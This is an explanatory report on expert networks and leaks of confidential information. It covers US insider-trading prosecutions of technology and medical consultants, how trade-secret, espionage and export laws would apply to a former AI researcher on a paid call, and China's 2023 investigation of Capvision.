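More calls also mean more chances for an improper disclosure. Suppose, for illustration, that one call in a hundred includes one. Five calls would have about a 5% chance of including at least one disclosure, and 50 calls would have about a 40% chance. If a client switched from five human-led calls to 50 AI-led ones, the AI-led calls would need a disclosure rate one-tenth as high to keep the expected number of disclosures the same.

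## What the criminal cases proved

Criminal cases are the best evidence of what experts have said when they did not expect anyone to check. Between 2010 and 2014, several people pleaded guilty or lost at trial in US courts over confidential information that experts had disclosed in paid consultations. The convictions all concerned share trading. None of the experts worked for an AI model developer, but some worked for chip makers and electronics manufacturers, and one passed on Nvidia's unpublished results.

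### Technology employees at Primary Global Research

Primary Global Research (PGR) was a California expert network that charged hedge funds for calls with people in the technology industry. Investigators reached it through an earlier case against Raj Rajaratnam, the founder of the Galleon hedge funds. In December 2010 FBI agents arrested three of PGR's consultants, and a fourth had pleaded guilty six days earlier. Prosecutors said PGR had paid the four more than $400,000 to take part in calls with clients.

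All four consultants were also employees of technology companies. eWeek's *Ex-AMD, Dell Employees Charged in Insider Trading Case* names them as Mark Longoria of AMD, Daniel DeVore of Dell, Walter Shimoon of Flextronics and Manosha Karunatilaka of TSMC. Prosecutors charged a fifth consultant, Winifred Jiau, soon afterwards.

| Expert | What the expert passed on | Payment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
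| Longoria, AMD | AMD's revenue, profit margins, prices and sales by product | Estimates from $130,000 to over $200,000 | Guilty plea; time served, two years' supervised release, $170,000 forfeited |
| DeVore, Dell | Dell's sales forecasts, and the prices and volumes of its purchases | About $145,000 | Guilty plea |
| Shimoon, Flextronics | Apple's sales figures and unreleased products, and a supplier's revenue | About $18,000 from PGR and $27,500 from another firm | Guilty plea; time served, two years' supervised release, $45,500 forfeited |
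| Karunatilaka, TSMC | Product sales and shipments, according to the charges | Part of the $400,000 total | Charged with fraud and conspiracy |
| Jiau, consultant | Unpublished results of Marvell and Nvidia | Over $200,000 | Convicted at trial; four years in prison, $3.1 million forfeited |

Longoria managed part of the supply chain at AMD, which designs processors. From 2007 to 2010 he routinely told PGR's clients the average prices and sales figures for all of AMD's product lines, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Technology Company Insiders Sentenced In Manhattan Federal Court For Insider Trading* (2013). For two quarters in 2009 he also gave them AMD's revenue and gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs. One New York hedge fund made about $2 million by trading on what he said.

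The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, said Longoria could see sales figures himself but got other financial numbers from a colleague, eWeek reported. A client may therefore learn more than an expert's job title suggests, because the expert can ask a colleague before the call. Longoria had also passed on confidential information about the disk-drive maker Western Digital in 2006.

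DeVore bought components for Dell. His information about Dell's purchases also covered its suppliers, and Computerwoche names Western Digital and Seagate among them. An investor who learns how many disk drives a large customer is buying, and at what price, knows something about the drive makers' next results. Someone who buys servers for an AI company could reveal similar information about its suppliers.

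Karunatilaka managed customer accounts at TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips designed by other firms. According to Evertiq, he was accused of providing information on product sales and shipments. A chip maker's shipments can show how much its customers expect to sell. TSMC now makes Nvidia's AI chips, so someone in a similar job there might know how many of those chips will reach the market.

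Early reports differ on the fees. The SEC said Longoria had collected more than $130,000 between January 2008 and March 2010, but Computerwoche cites prosecutors as saying he collected more than $200,000 over two years. According to the San Diego Reader, prosecutors first said PGR had paid Shimoon more than $22,000. They later said it was about $18,000. The later figure is safer to use because it came after his guilty plea and is consistent with the court's forfeiture order, which equals the $18,000 plus the $27,500 he earned elsewhere.

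### What a supplier disclosed about Apple

Shimoon was a director of business development at Flextronics, which manufactured electronics for other companies and supplied Apple with camera and charger components. On 1 October 2009 he spoke by phone with a hedge fund employee who was secretly cooperating with the FBI, which recorded the call. Shimoon gave the caller Apple's third-quarter iPhone sales before Apple had published them, according to the criminal complaint described in *At Apple you can get fired for saying K48* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2010).

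Shimoon also described a secret Apple product on the recording, which AppleInsider quotes: "It's a new category altogether. I believe it's called K48." K48 was the iPad, which Apple announced almost four months later. He seems to have understood how closely Apple guarded the project, since Elmer-DeWitt's headline quotes the remark that Apple employees could lose their jobs for saying its name.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's account of the guilty pleas and sentencing, Shimoon also revealed that the iPhone Apple planned to launch in 2010 would have two cameras, which would allow video calls. He told John Kinnucan, who ran a research firm that sold information to fund managers, and a cooperating witness who claimed to represent a PGR client. Shimoon knew that such disclosures broke his duties to Flextronics or its confidentiality agreements with Apple.

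Of all the US cases, this one comes closest to what an AI company might fear from an expert call. A supplier's employee told people who paid for his knowledge how many cameras a customer's unreleased phone would have. That fact took one sentence to convey and is much simpler than a training method, so the case doesn't show that experts can usefully explain advanced engineering on a call.

Shimoon also disclosed the revenue of OmniVision, which supplied Flextronics. A hedge fund in White Plains, New York, traded on that information and made more than $750,000. Shimoon was therefore a source on both his employer's customer and its supplier, and a ban on discussing Flextronics would not have covered either company.

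Walter Shimoon told the judge that PGR had paid him $200 an hour, according to Evertiq's *Walter Shimoon pleads guilty* (2011). At that rate, $18,000 would cover about 90 hours. "On these calls, I offered specific non-public information," he said. The SEC said he had spoken to at least 11 hedge funds over 14 months and leaked tips to some of them, according to Bloomberg's *Primary Global Consultant Passed Tips to Hedge Funds, SEC Says*. The other funds may have had ordinary conversations with him.

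### How Nvidia's results reached hedge funds

Jiau, who lived in Fremont, California, collected information from people inside Nvidia and Marvell, another chip designer, and passed it to hedge funds. One of her sources at Marvell was Stanley Ng, who managed the company's financial reporting to the SEC. Courthouse News' *Another Guilty Plea to Inside Trading* reports that Ng pleaded guilty to giving Marvell's information to Jiau and Son Ngoc Nguyen. Nguyen also pleaded guilty.

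Noah Freeman, a former analyst at the hedge fund firm SAC Capital, received Jiau's tips about both chip companies and later pleaded guilty, according to Fox Business' *Jiau Sentenced to 4 Years in Prison for Insider Trading*. According to the criminal complaint, managers at two hedge funds got Marvell's figures for two quarters of 2008 before they were published. OCWorkbench, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, reports that one of the funds allegedly made more than $820,000 from the figures.

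The money grew at each step. Ng made $6,464. Jiau received more than $200,000, and the hedge funds made more than $3 million, according to Courthouse News. Ng was two steps away from the people who traded on his information, and he might have asked for more if he had known what it would earn for the funds. An employee who talks to an acquaintance may not think of the conversation as selling a secret, even if the acquaintance is about to sell it.

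Jiau's case was the first expert-network case to go to trial. The jury convicted her in June 2011 after deliberating for six hours, and Judge Jed Rakoff sentenced her to four years that September. Federal guidelines, which he did not have to follow, recommended at least eight years and one month. He also ordered her to forfeit $3.1 million, roughly the funds' proceeds and about 15 times what she had earned.

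Jiau's case also shows that checking an expert's employment history can fail to reveal where their information comes from. Much of what she sold was information other people had learned through their jobs, so a network could confirm every employer on her profile and still not know who was supplying her with figures. She couldn't plausibly have described the figures as her own professional experience, but a client who only wanted the numbers had little reason to ask about their source.

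In 2008 Nvidia mainly sold chips for computer graphics, and hedge funds wanted its results because they would move the share price. The case doesn't show that Jiau knew how Nvidia designed its chips or what any particular customer had ordered. An early look at Nvidia's results would reveal more about AI today, because a large part of its revenue now comes from companies building AI data centres, but the results would still give only a total.

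### The Alzheimer's trial

The largest of these cases concerned bapineuzumab, a drug that two pharmaceutical companies, Elan and Wyeth, were jointly testing as a treatment for Alzheimer's disease. Mathew Martoma managed a portfolio of health-care shares at SAC Capital, with $400 million to $500 million to invest. He asked expert networks to arrange consultations with doctors who knew about the disease, and two of the doctors he met were working on the trial. The Second Circuit's appeal decision, *United States v. Martoma* (2017), describes what followed.

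Sidney Gilman, a neurologist at the University of Michigan, chaired the committee that monitored the trial's safety. He consulted through GLG and spoke to Martoma about 43 times, at around $1,000 an hour. His committee role required him to keep the results confidential, and his consulting contract also barred him from disclosing confidential information. He still told Martoma what the committee had learned about the drug's safety.

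The consultations gradually became better timed because Gilman told Martoma when the committee would next meet, and Martoma booked calls for shortly afterwards. He could then ask about new data while it was fresh.

Martoma's second source was Joel Ross, a doctor who ran part of the trial. Ross charged about $1,500 an hour and met Martoma many times between 2006 and July 2008. He told Martoma how his own patients were responding and how many people were taking part in the study. Neither doctor yet knew whether the drug worked better than a placebo across the whole trial, which was the most important result.

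In June 2008 Elan and Wyeth published preliminary results that they called encouraging, and Elan's shares rose. The companies then chose Gilman to present the full results at a conference on 29 July. He first saw them in mid-July and was initially euphoric, but he soon found two major weaknesses in the evidence that the drug worked.

The next steps took less than a week:

| Date in July 2008 | What happened |
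|---|---|
| 17 | Gilman discussed the results with Martoma by phone for about 90 minutes, and Martoma bought a plane ticket to Michigan |
| 19 | In his office, Gilman showed Martoma the slides with the results and went through the data |
| 20 | Martoma emailed SAC's owner, Steven Cohen, to say that he had something important to discuss, and they talked for about 20 minutes |
| 21 | SAC began to sell and to bet on a fall in both companies' shares |

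Elan's shares started to fall while Gilman was still presenting. By the end of the next day they had lost about 42%, and Wyeth's had lost 12%. SAC's trades had made about $80.3 million and avoided $194.6 million in losses. Martoma received a $9 million bonus, based largely on these trades.

If each of Gilman's 43 consultations had lasted an hour, his fees would have totaled about $43,000. SAC's combined benefit was more than 6,000 times that amount. Such fees are a poor measure of what the expert's information is worth to the client, because Gilman charged for his time, while SAC's benefit depended on the size of its holdings.

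A jury convicted Martoma in February 2014, and he later received nine years in prison, one of the longest sentences for insider trading, according to Law360 (2017). Prosecutors had agreed not to charge Gilman, who testified against him.

### From consultant to personal contact

Gilman, a professor, first met Martoma through the expert network, according to SEC Actions' *The Martoma Insider Trading Decision*. By July 2008 their relationship was close enough that Martoma could call Gilman a day after Gilman saw the results, visit his office two days after that, and be shown confidential slides in person.

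Under US law, a person who trades on a tip generally commits insider trading only if the source gained some personal benefit from giving it. The trial judge told jurors that the benefit could be money, a friendship or a useful business contact. On appeal, Martoma argued that he and Gilman had not been close enough for their relationship to count as such a benefit.

Two of the three appeal judges upheld the conviction in 2017. They held that a gift of information could support a conviction even if the giver and recipient were not close. They also found overwhelming evidence that at least one of the doctors had gained financially, so any mistake in the jury instructions would not have changed the result. The third judge, Rosemary Pooler, disagreed, and her dissent from the court's revised decision (Pooler, 2018) objected that the earlier ruling let jurors convict on speculation about whether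 Gilman wanted to be Martoma's friend.

Her objection is fair about friendship, which is hard to prove and easy to imagine afterwards. Payment is more straightforward. When a client pays for a consultation by the hour, the fee itself can be the benefit that prosecutors need to show, so they don't have to prove that the expert and the caller were friends.

### How the disclosures happened

The experts in these cases disclosed confidential information repeatedly, Longoria for about three years, Shimoon for about two, and Gilman over dozens of consultations. Repeated calls help a client who wants improper information, because the client can compare what the expert said about one quarter with the results the company later publishes. After two or three accurate tips, the client knows which expert to call again. A client could check tips about an AI company's release dates and revenue in the same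 way, but could check a training method only with the hardware to try it.

Experts disclosed a good deal of confidential information on the network's own calls as well as in private. Longoria gave his AMD figures on PGR calls, and Shimoon told the court that he had shared his information on them too. Kinnucan also paid Shimoon privately, and paid him more than PGR did. Gilman went through the final results with Martoma in his own office. A compliance officer who listened to every network call could have caught Longoria but would have missed that meeting.

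Listening to the calls would have helped only if the listener wanted to stop the disclosures. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Longoria and Shimoon gave confidential information to PGR's employees as well as its clients. The SEC sued two of those employees, Bob Nguyen (whose case is unrelated to Son Ngoc Nguyen's) and James Fleishman, for allegedly helping the consultants. Bob Nguyen pleaded guilty. A jury convicted Fleishman in 2011, and Rakoff sentenced him to 30 months in prison.

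In the Gilman case, by contrast, prosecutors built their case around the doctors and the trader. The contract Gilman signed contained the right rule, but the network relied on his promise to follow it, and he broke that promise. A network can leak secrets because its staff take part, as at PGR, or because they trust an expert who has decided to break the rules. Firing dishonest employees would solve only the first problem.

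People who cooperated received lighter sentences. Longoria and Shimoon pleaded guilty under cooperation agreements and served no further time after sentencing, while Jiau and Martoma went to trial and received long prison terms. The sentences are therefore a poor measure of how much harm each disclosure did. Shimoon revealed Apple's product plans, but most of the prosecutors' figures for losses and profits concern other people's trades.

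### How common was it?

The recording of the K48 call is very good evidence of what Shimoon said, so nobody has to rely on his memory or a client's notes. But the FBI chose whom to record based on existing suspicions, and the caller was helping the investigation. The recording shows how much Shimoon would reveal to an interested caller, not how often ordinary clients tried to obtain such information.

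Guilty pleas have a similar limit. Longoria's plea established that he committed specific crimes, including lying to investigators. But people who plead guilty have reasons to help prosecutors find others, so an investigation tends to spread through people who know one another. Several PGR staff and consultants were convicted partly because they broke the law and partly because finding one of them helped investigators find the next. The same effort at another network might have found more cases or very few.

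When prosecutors announced the charges, Preet Bharara, the US attorney in Manhattan, described the accused as "a corrupt network of insiders" at leading technology companies. His description turned out to be largely right about them, but it did not cover the thousands of other people who took paid calls in the same years.

The small number of convictions also does not show that improper disclosure is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that experts shared something they had no right to share in one in a thousand of the 4.4 million interactions GLG counted. There would then be 4,400 improper disclosures, and Gilman's 43 consultations would account for about 1% of them even if he had broken the rules every time. The known cases are consistent with that rate and with a far lower one.

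Prosecutors are also more likely to notice a leak that leads to a suspicious trade, as Gilman's did. The Justice Department doesn't name any trade that followed Shimoon's remark about the iPhone's cameras, and one of the two people he told was working with investigators. If both had been product managers at a rival phone maker, Apple might never have found out.

A more recent case in South Korea shows another way for a leak to become visible. Prosecutors indicted a former Samsung Electronics employee and the head of a company that makes money from patents, according to The Asia Business Daily. They say that a Samsung employee leaked the company's negotiating strategy, and that the patent company used it to win a $30 million deal. The alleged collusion was between the two sides of a negotiation and didn't involve an expert network, and an indictment is not a conviction. But someone could easily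 convey the same information in an hour's call. A data-centre operator negotiating with an AI company would benefit just as much from knowing the highest price the AI company would pay, and its success might look like just good bargaining.

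## Which laws cover a call about an AI company

Suppose a researcher signed a confidentiality agreement when she joined an American AI company, and left the company six months ago. An expert network now pays her for an hour's call with an undisclosed client, and she describes an unpublished training method that made her old team's models a third cheaper to train. Whether anyone has broken US law depends largely on who the client is and what it does with the method, and she doesn't know either of those things.

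### Insider trading

US insider-trading law comes mostly from court decisions about the general ban on securities fraud in Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and the SEC's Rule 10b-5. For a tip to violate this law, the person who gave it must have broken a duty of trust or confidence and gained something personally. An agreement to keep information confidential can create such a duty, so the researcher probably still had one after she left. Her fee would probably be enough to count as a personal gain.

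The information must be material. A method that cuts training costs by a third might well be material to a developer that spends billions of dollars on training, but a slightly better way to remove duplicate web pages probably wouldn't be.

Insider-trading law also requires that somebody bought or sold a security, and that the client knew, or had reason to know, that the researcher was breaking a duty. If the client is a rival developer that only tries the method on its own models, nobody has traded, so the law doesn't apply, however much the secret was worth.

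The ban also applies to shares in private companies, because they are securities and a federal court has noted that the ban covers "any security", according to Carlton Fields' *sec cultivates shadow trading theory*. A fund that used the researcher's tip to buy such shares from an employee who didn't know about the method could be liable. But private shares are hard to buy, and the seller is often the company itself, which already has the information and can't complain that the buyer had it too. Most clients who hear something about a private developer therefore have no easy way to trade on it.

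### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic is now a public company. It announced on 26 October that it had filed to list on the Nasdaq exchange (Anthropic, 2026), and its shares began trading on 19 November. It raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The previous record was $75 billion, raised in June by SpaceX, which had bought the AI developer xAI.

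ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed preliminary papers in June. Such a filing lets a company begin the SEC's review before it publishes its finances. OpenAI had not listed its shares by early December.

If the researcher had worked at Anthropic, a hedge fund could now trade on her tip within minutes. Regulators would also be more likely to notice, because they can look for unusual trades before an announcement. Employees can now trade too. Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, reports that Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day.

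A listing may also speed up the spread of what experts say. If AlphaSense applies its usual, shorter delay for listed companies, subscribers will now see transcripts of calls about Anthropic 76 days sooner. Quarterly reports will disclose some of the company's finances, but not how it trains its models.

### Shadow trading

A client who can't buy shares in a private AI company may still be able to buy or sell shares in its suppliers. Lawyers use the term "shadow trading" for trading one company's shares using confidential information about another.

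This could be very profitable in AI. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value after investors learned how little DeepSeek, a private Chinese company, said it had spent training its models. DeepSeek had published its work, so anyone could lawfully trade on it. A client who heard about a similar saving from our researcher before publication might expect chip makers' shares to fall and bet against them.

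SEC v. Panuwat is the main test of whether it is illegal to trade in one company's securities using confidential news about another. Matthew Panuwat was an executive at Medivation, a drug company. In August 2016 he learned that Pfizer was about to buy it, and within minutes he bought options on shares in Incyte, another drug company. The news could make investors think Incyte was also worth more to a buyer. A jury found him liable in a civil case in April 2024. The judge imposed the maximum penalty of $321,197.40, according to Proskauer's *Court Upholds SEC’s Victory in “Shadow Trading” Case* (2024). The maximum is three times the profit, so he had made about $107,000.

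The trial court reasoned that the news was material to Incyte because both companies were in the same small part of the drug market, as The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider “Shadow” Theory of Insider Trading* explains. The court also held that the SEC did not have to prove Panuwat knew his employer prohibited the trades. According to Patterson Belknap's *Shadow Trading Conviction Draws Maximum Penalty*, the SEC had to show that he knowingly misused the information to trade, in breach of a duty to its source.

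The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, heard Panuwat's appeal on 11 June 2026 and had published no ruling by early December. Akin Gump's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026) describes a divided hearing. Judge Lawrence VanDyke called the SEC's argument "very fuzzy" and suggested that a wrong jury instruction could require a new trial. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen thought the SEC might still win if there was evidence that the two companies were competitors. If the court upholds the verdict, it will be the first federal appeals court to accept the SEC's theory.

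Much of the argument was about Medivation's trading policy, which banned employees from using its secrets to trade in other public companies, including "significant collaborators, customers, partners, suppliers or competitors". Panuwat says this list was complete and Incyte fit none of its categories. Even if he wins on this point, a similar policy at an AI company would cover its chip maker, which is a supplier, and its cloud provider, which is often also a partner.

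But our researcher's case is harder to prove than Panuwat's, because he was a current employee who traded for himself, while she has left her job and the client did the trading. The SEC would have to combine a disputed theory with the ordinary rules on tips, and show that the client had reason to know she was breaking her duty. It would also have to show that the method mattered to the supplier. A one-third saving at one developer might reduce demand for chips, or the developer might use the savings to train a larger model.

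### Suing over a trade secret

Trade-secret law fits the call better than insider-trading law because it can apply even if nobody trades on the information. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a company sue in federal court over the misappropriation of a trade secret. The statute covers technical information of every kind, including methods, "whether tangible or intangible" (text published online by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency). The information must be valuable and reasonably well protected, and others who could profit from it must not be able to find it out readily by proper means.

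The researcher's method probably qualifies as a trade secret if the company restricted access to it and told staff to keep it confidential. She would be liable for disclosing it without permission if she knew, or had reason to know, that she had a duty to keep it secret when she learned it. She would find it hard to argue that she didn't know, given the agreement she signed.

The client's legal position depends on how the conversation went. The statute lists persuading somebody to break a duty of secrecy as one of the "improper means" of obtaining a secret. A client who asked only about the market and was told the method unprompted has a better defence, but could become liable by using it or passing it on with reason to know where it came from. An undisclosed client therefore still has to consider the expert's duties to others, even though the expert can't consider the client's.

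A court can order the client to stop using the method and to pay for the owner's losses, plus any of the client's gains not already counted in those losses. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can add up to twice those damages. A client that saved $20 million by using the method could then owe $60 million, while the researcher earned perhaps $500 for the call. The owner must sue within three years of when it discovered the misappropriation, or should have discovered it with reasonable care.

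The company would have to show that rivals couldn't readily work out the method. In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit threw out a $40 million verdict for Comet Technologies because the trial judge had wrongly made the defendant prove that the claimed secrets could be discovered lawfully, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict*. That burden could be hard for an AI company to meet, because several teams often arrive at the same idea within months.

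The statute protects people who reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected crime or other violation of law. Telling a client on a paid expert call wouldn't qualify. Employers must mention this protection in their confidentiality agreements, and an employer that doesn't can't recover the extra damages or its legal fees from the employee.

### When the disclosure is a crime

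The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two crimes, theft of trade secrets (18 U.S.C. § 1832) and economic espionage (§ 1831). Both can apply to calls that cross borders if the offender is American or part of the offence took place in the United States.

| | Civil claim | Theft of trade secrets | Economic espionage |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the expert must have known | That she had a duty to keep the method secret, or facts that should have told her so | At least that the information was proprietary and she had no permission to share it | The same, plus the foreign benefit |
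| Who must stand to benefit | Nobody in particular | Anyone except the owner, and the benefit must be economic | A foreign government, or a body or person acting for it; any kind of benefit counts |
| Harm to the owner | Affects the damages | She intended it or knew it would happen | Not required |
| Maximum prison term | None | 10 years | 15 years |

Courts disagree about what a defendant must have known. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024), one appeals court held in 2023 that it was enough for the defendant to know the information was proprietary. A California trial court had earlier required proof that the defendant knew it was a trade secret. The stricter test would help an expert who thought she was describing ordinary professional experience. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think former AI staff could easily make that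 mistake.

The Justice Department argues that a person can steal a secret by memorising it, so she wouldn't have to take any files. But it also accepts that the Act doesn't cover people who use their "lawfully developed knowledge, skill, or abilities". It prefers cases with physical evidence, partly because defendants can say that two people had the same idea. A recording or transcript of the call would therefore help prosecutors a great deal.

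Trying to obtain a secret is also a crime. The Congressional Research Service cites appeals courts that have held that this applies even when the information was not secret, as long as the defendant believed it was. A client who set out to buy the method could therefore be guilty even if the researcher refused to discuss it. Prosecutors would still need evidence of the client's intent and of a substantial step towards getting the method.

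### Proving a benefit to a foreign government

Economic espionage requires that the defendant intended to benefit a foreign government or knew that the offence would do so. The benefit can be strategic or reputational as well as economic, and it need not occur. The law also covers benefits to organisations that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or manages. A private Chinese AI company doesn't meet this test just because it is Chinese.

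The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, shows how hard economic espionage can be to prove. A jury convicted him in early 2026 of economic espionage and of stealing Google's AI secrets. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions but upheld those for theft, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) and Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. He found too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government. Ding is appealing the remaining convictions, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports.

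Our researcher would be harder still to convict of espionage, because she doesn't know who the client is. Even if the client turned out to be a Chinese ministry, she would lack the required intent or knowledge, unless prosecutors could show that she strongly suspected this and deliberately avoided confirming it. The people who arranged the call for the ministry would have no such defence. Hiding the client's identity may protect the expert from the most serious charge while making it easier for a foreign government to approach her.

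### When talking counts as exporting

Under the Export Administration Regulations, which the US Commerce Department enforces, explaining controlled technology to someone abroad can count as an export. So can explaining it in the United States to a foreign person, broadly someone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident or refugee. The regulations call this a "deemed export". A call between two people in New York can be an export to China if the client's analyst is a Chinese citizen on a work visa.

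Many exports don't need a licence. The regulations don't cover published information, and whether sharing anything else requires a licence depends on the technology, the country, the recipient and the intended use. The department's list of controlled technology has mainly covered how to design and make things such as advanced chips and the computers that contain them. In January 2025 the department added the weights of the most powerful unpublished models, but that May it said it would not enforce the new rule and planned to rescind it. The rule did not cover general know-how about training.

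The researcher could therefore explain her method to many foreign clients without an export licence, even if this broke her confidentiality agreement. She would generally need a licence if the client was on the Entity List, the department's register of restricted organisations. Zhipu, a Chinese developer of language models, was added in January 2025. The department also warned in May 2025 that Americans may need a licence for services they know could help train AI models for Chinese military intelligence or for weapons of mass destruction.

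A separate rule limits what "US persons", including citizens and permanent residents living abroad, can do for advanced chip production in China. Commerce introduced it in October 2022 and revised it over the next two years. US persons need a licence to supply or service items for plants that make advanced chips, including processors at the 16/14-nanometre generation or below, even if the items have no other connection to the United States. "Items" includes technology, so an American engineer who explained on a call how to fix a production step at such a plant could break the rule.

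The 2023 revision exempted individuals who work for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries. An expert might argue that the exemption covers a call taken for an American network, but that argument would be risky because the plant would use the advice. The rule matters more to former employees of chip makers and their equipment suppliers than to our researcher, whose method doesn't help anyone make chips.

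Not knowing the client is a weaker excuse under these regulations than in an espionage case. They define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness when a person deliberately avoids the facts. The government can also impose civil penalties without proving that the speaker knew a licence was required. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison. An expert can't rely on a year-old compliance tutorial, because Commerce changes its lists often, sometimes with immediate effect.

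### Rules for funds that buy calls

Federal law also requires investment advisers, including the firms that manage hedge funds, to maintain and enforce written policies to prevent the misuse of material non-public information. It doesn't ban expert calls or prescribe exactly how to supervise them.

Massachusetts adopted a stricter rule after the first expert-network arrests. Since December 2011, advisers covered by the rule have had to get a signed statement from the expert before a paid consultation. The statement must describe the expert's relevant confidentiality restrictions and include a promise not to disclose confidential information. The expert must confirm before each later call that the statement is still accurate. An adviser who still receives material confidential information can't trade the affected securities until the information becomes public.

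The statement would make our researcher think about her old agreement before speaking. It also covers confidential information that isn't important enough to move a share price, which could include most training methods. But like the promises networks already collect, it relies on her honesty. The rule is also aimed at advisers the state supervises, and most large hedge fund managers register with the SEC instead.

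The SEC's examination staff described common failings at those larger firms in an April 2022 risk alert. Some advisers did not track their calls with experts or review detailed notes of them. Some did not check employees' trading in listed companies in industries similar to those the calls covered. That last check could catch shadow trading, such as a bet against an AI company's chip supplier, which a compliance officer would miss by looking only for trades in the AI company's own shares. The alert created no new obligations, but a firm that ignored it would have trouble defending its policies.

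Consultancies and corporations, which account for more than half of spending on expert networks, don't have to follow these rules unless they are also investment advisers. A consultancy may be working for a fund that must follow them, but an AI developer seeking a rival's training method doesn't have to.

### What no statute clearly reaches

The hardest case is a mosaic, in which the client works out a secret from separate clues. Suppose the researcher says only that her team stopped buying one kind of data, a supplier mentions a change in orders, and the client infers the method from these facts. Trade-secret law can protect a collection of facts that the owner has kept together and secret, but it also allows "independent derivation". A court would have to decide whether the client worked out the method by its own reasoning or obtained it piece by piece from people who owed the company a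 duty of confidentiality. If none of the pieces was secret, the company would probably have a weak claim.

The line between a secret and an expert's own skill is also unclear. The researcher can tell a client that training runs often fail because of bad data, since she could have learned that anywhere. She probably can't reveal the exact test her old company uses to find bad data. A remark such as "I wouldn't bother with that approach" falls between the two. It sounds like professional judgement, but it may reveal the result of an experiment that cost her old company millions of dollars.

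Prosecutors can also use other statutes, including the wire fraud statute, which can cover a scheme to obtain a company's confidential information by deception. That statute would better fit a client that lied about its identity to get the method than one that said nothing and let the network withhold the client's name.

Congress has not passed a law specifically for expert networks. The statutes described here don't give the researcher a general right to know who is paying for her answers, or require the network to tell her former employer that the call took place.

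## What China's case against Capvision alleged

In May 2023 Chinese state media accused Capvision, the country's largest expert network, of helping foreign clients buy state secrets. The Chinese authorities' complaint differed from that of American prosecutors, who took an interest in expert calls because hedge funds were trading on what they learned. The state media reports also described what happened to two Capvision experts, in enough detail to show how a network might wear down someone who had refused to answer.

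### China's largest expert network

Former Bain & Company consultants and Morgan Stanley bankers set up Capvision in Shanghai, according to Consultancy.asia's *Capvision completes government-supervised rectification in China* (2023). In 2022 the company applied to sell shares in Hong Kong. Young summarises its prospectus in *Capvision Tempts Investors With Fast Growth, Fat Margins in Hong Kong IPO*. Revenue in the first nine months of 2021 was 676 million yuan ($107 million), up 43% on a year earlier, and nearly 90% of it came from expert consultations. Financial institutions made up 71% of customers. About 13% of the experts worked in technology.

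Clients paid between 500 yuan ($71) and $10,000 an hour, according to a feature in the Taipei Times (2023), and former government officials were the most expensive. One carmaker used expert networks to find people in industry associations who knew how officials were thinking about emission standards, then adjusted its production plans.

The Wire China's *Under the Cap* (2023) points out that Capvision was a Chinese company and that its investors included prominent people and companies with connections to the state. In 2016 the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, praised Capvision for its "robust compliance network". Some newspapers called it a US firm because it also had a head office in New York.

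Sources disagree about when Capvision was founded and how many experts it had. Global Times' *Leading consulting company probed in counter-espionage action for safeguarding national security* (2023) gives 2006 and more than 450,000 experts. Jiang's *Capvision accused of abetting foreign spy services* (2023) gives 2008 and 500,000. Both reports appeared in state-run newspapers on the same day and cite the company's website. The prospectus lists 230,000 experts at the end of 2018 and 395,000 in September 2021, while the state broadcaster's figure was just over 300,000.

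Growth could explain much of the spread in the expert counts. Capvision was adding about 60,000 people a year, so it would have passed 300,000 in early 2020 and approached 500,000 by the time of the raids. The police may have used an old count. Young thinks the company's own figures are "almost certainly inflated", and a person on file may never have taken a call.

### The broadcast of 8 May 2023

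On 8 May, China Central Television (CCTV), the state broadcaster, aired a 15-minute prime-time programme about Capvision. Jiangsu's provincial broadcaster reported the same day on a raid at the company's Suzhou branch. The East is Read's *China publicizes State Security investigation into consulting firm Capvision* translates both reports into English.

State security officers and officials from Suzhou's market regulator and statistics bureau questioned staff at Capvision's Suzhou office and inspected the premises. Other teams did the same in Shanghai, Beijing and Shenzhen as part of the same operation. The Jiangsu report gave no date for it beyond "recently". Television footage showed half-open laptops and full cups of coffee, which The Wire China took to imply that employees had left in a hurry.

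CCTV's case relied mainly on the accounts of police officers, two Capvision employees and the two experts. According to the programme, Capvision sought out influential people in defence, finance, energy, medicine and advanced technology, and had thousands of defence experts on file (Consultancy.asia puts the number at over 1,000). The programme alleged that managers on sensitive projects sent mass emails urging colleagues to phone military manufacturers and secret research units, and that staff advised experts to answer difficult questions through examples and analogies. When an expert was unsuitable for a client, Capvision allegedly let the expert use a false name and collect the fee through someone else's bank account.

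Capvision's legal department was supposed to review clients' questions before anyone looked for an expert. An employee named Zhao told CCTV that staff did not always involve the lawyers, and that the project manager usually decided whether a question was acceptable. Experts signed a contract that made them responsible for keeping secrets and for any legal consequences. Capvision did not tell them who the clients were, citing privacy.

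CCTV said Capvision received more than 2,000 payments, totaling more than $70 million, from over a hundred overseas companies between 2017 and 2020. It also said some of Capvision's overseas clients had close ties to foreign governments, armed forces or intelligence agencies, but did not name them.

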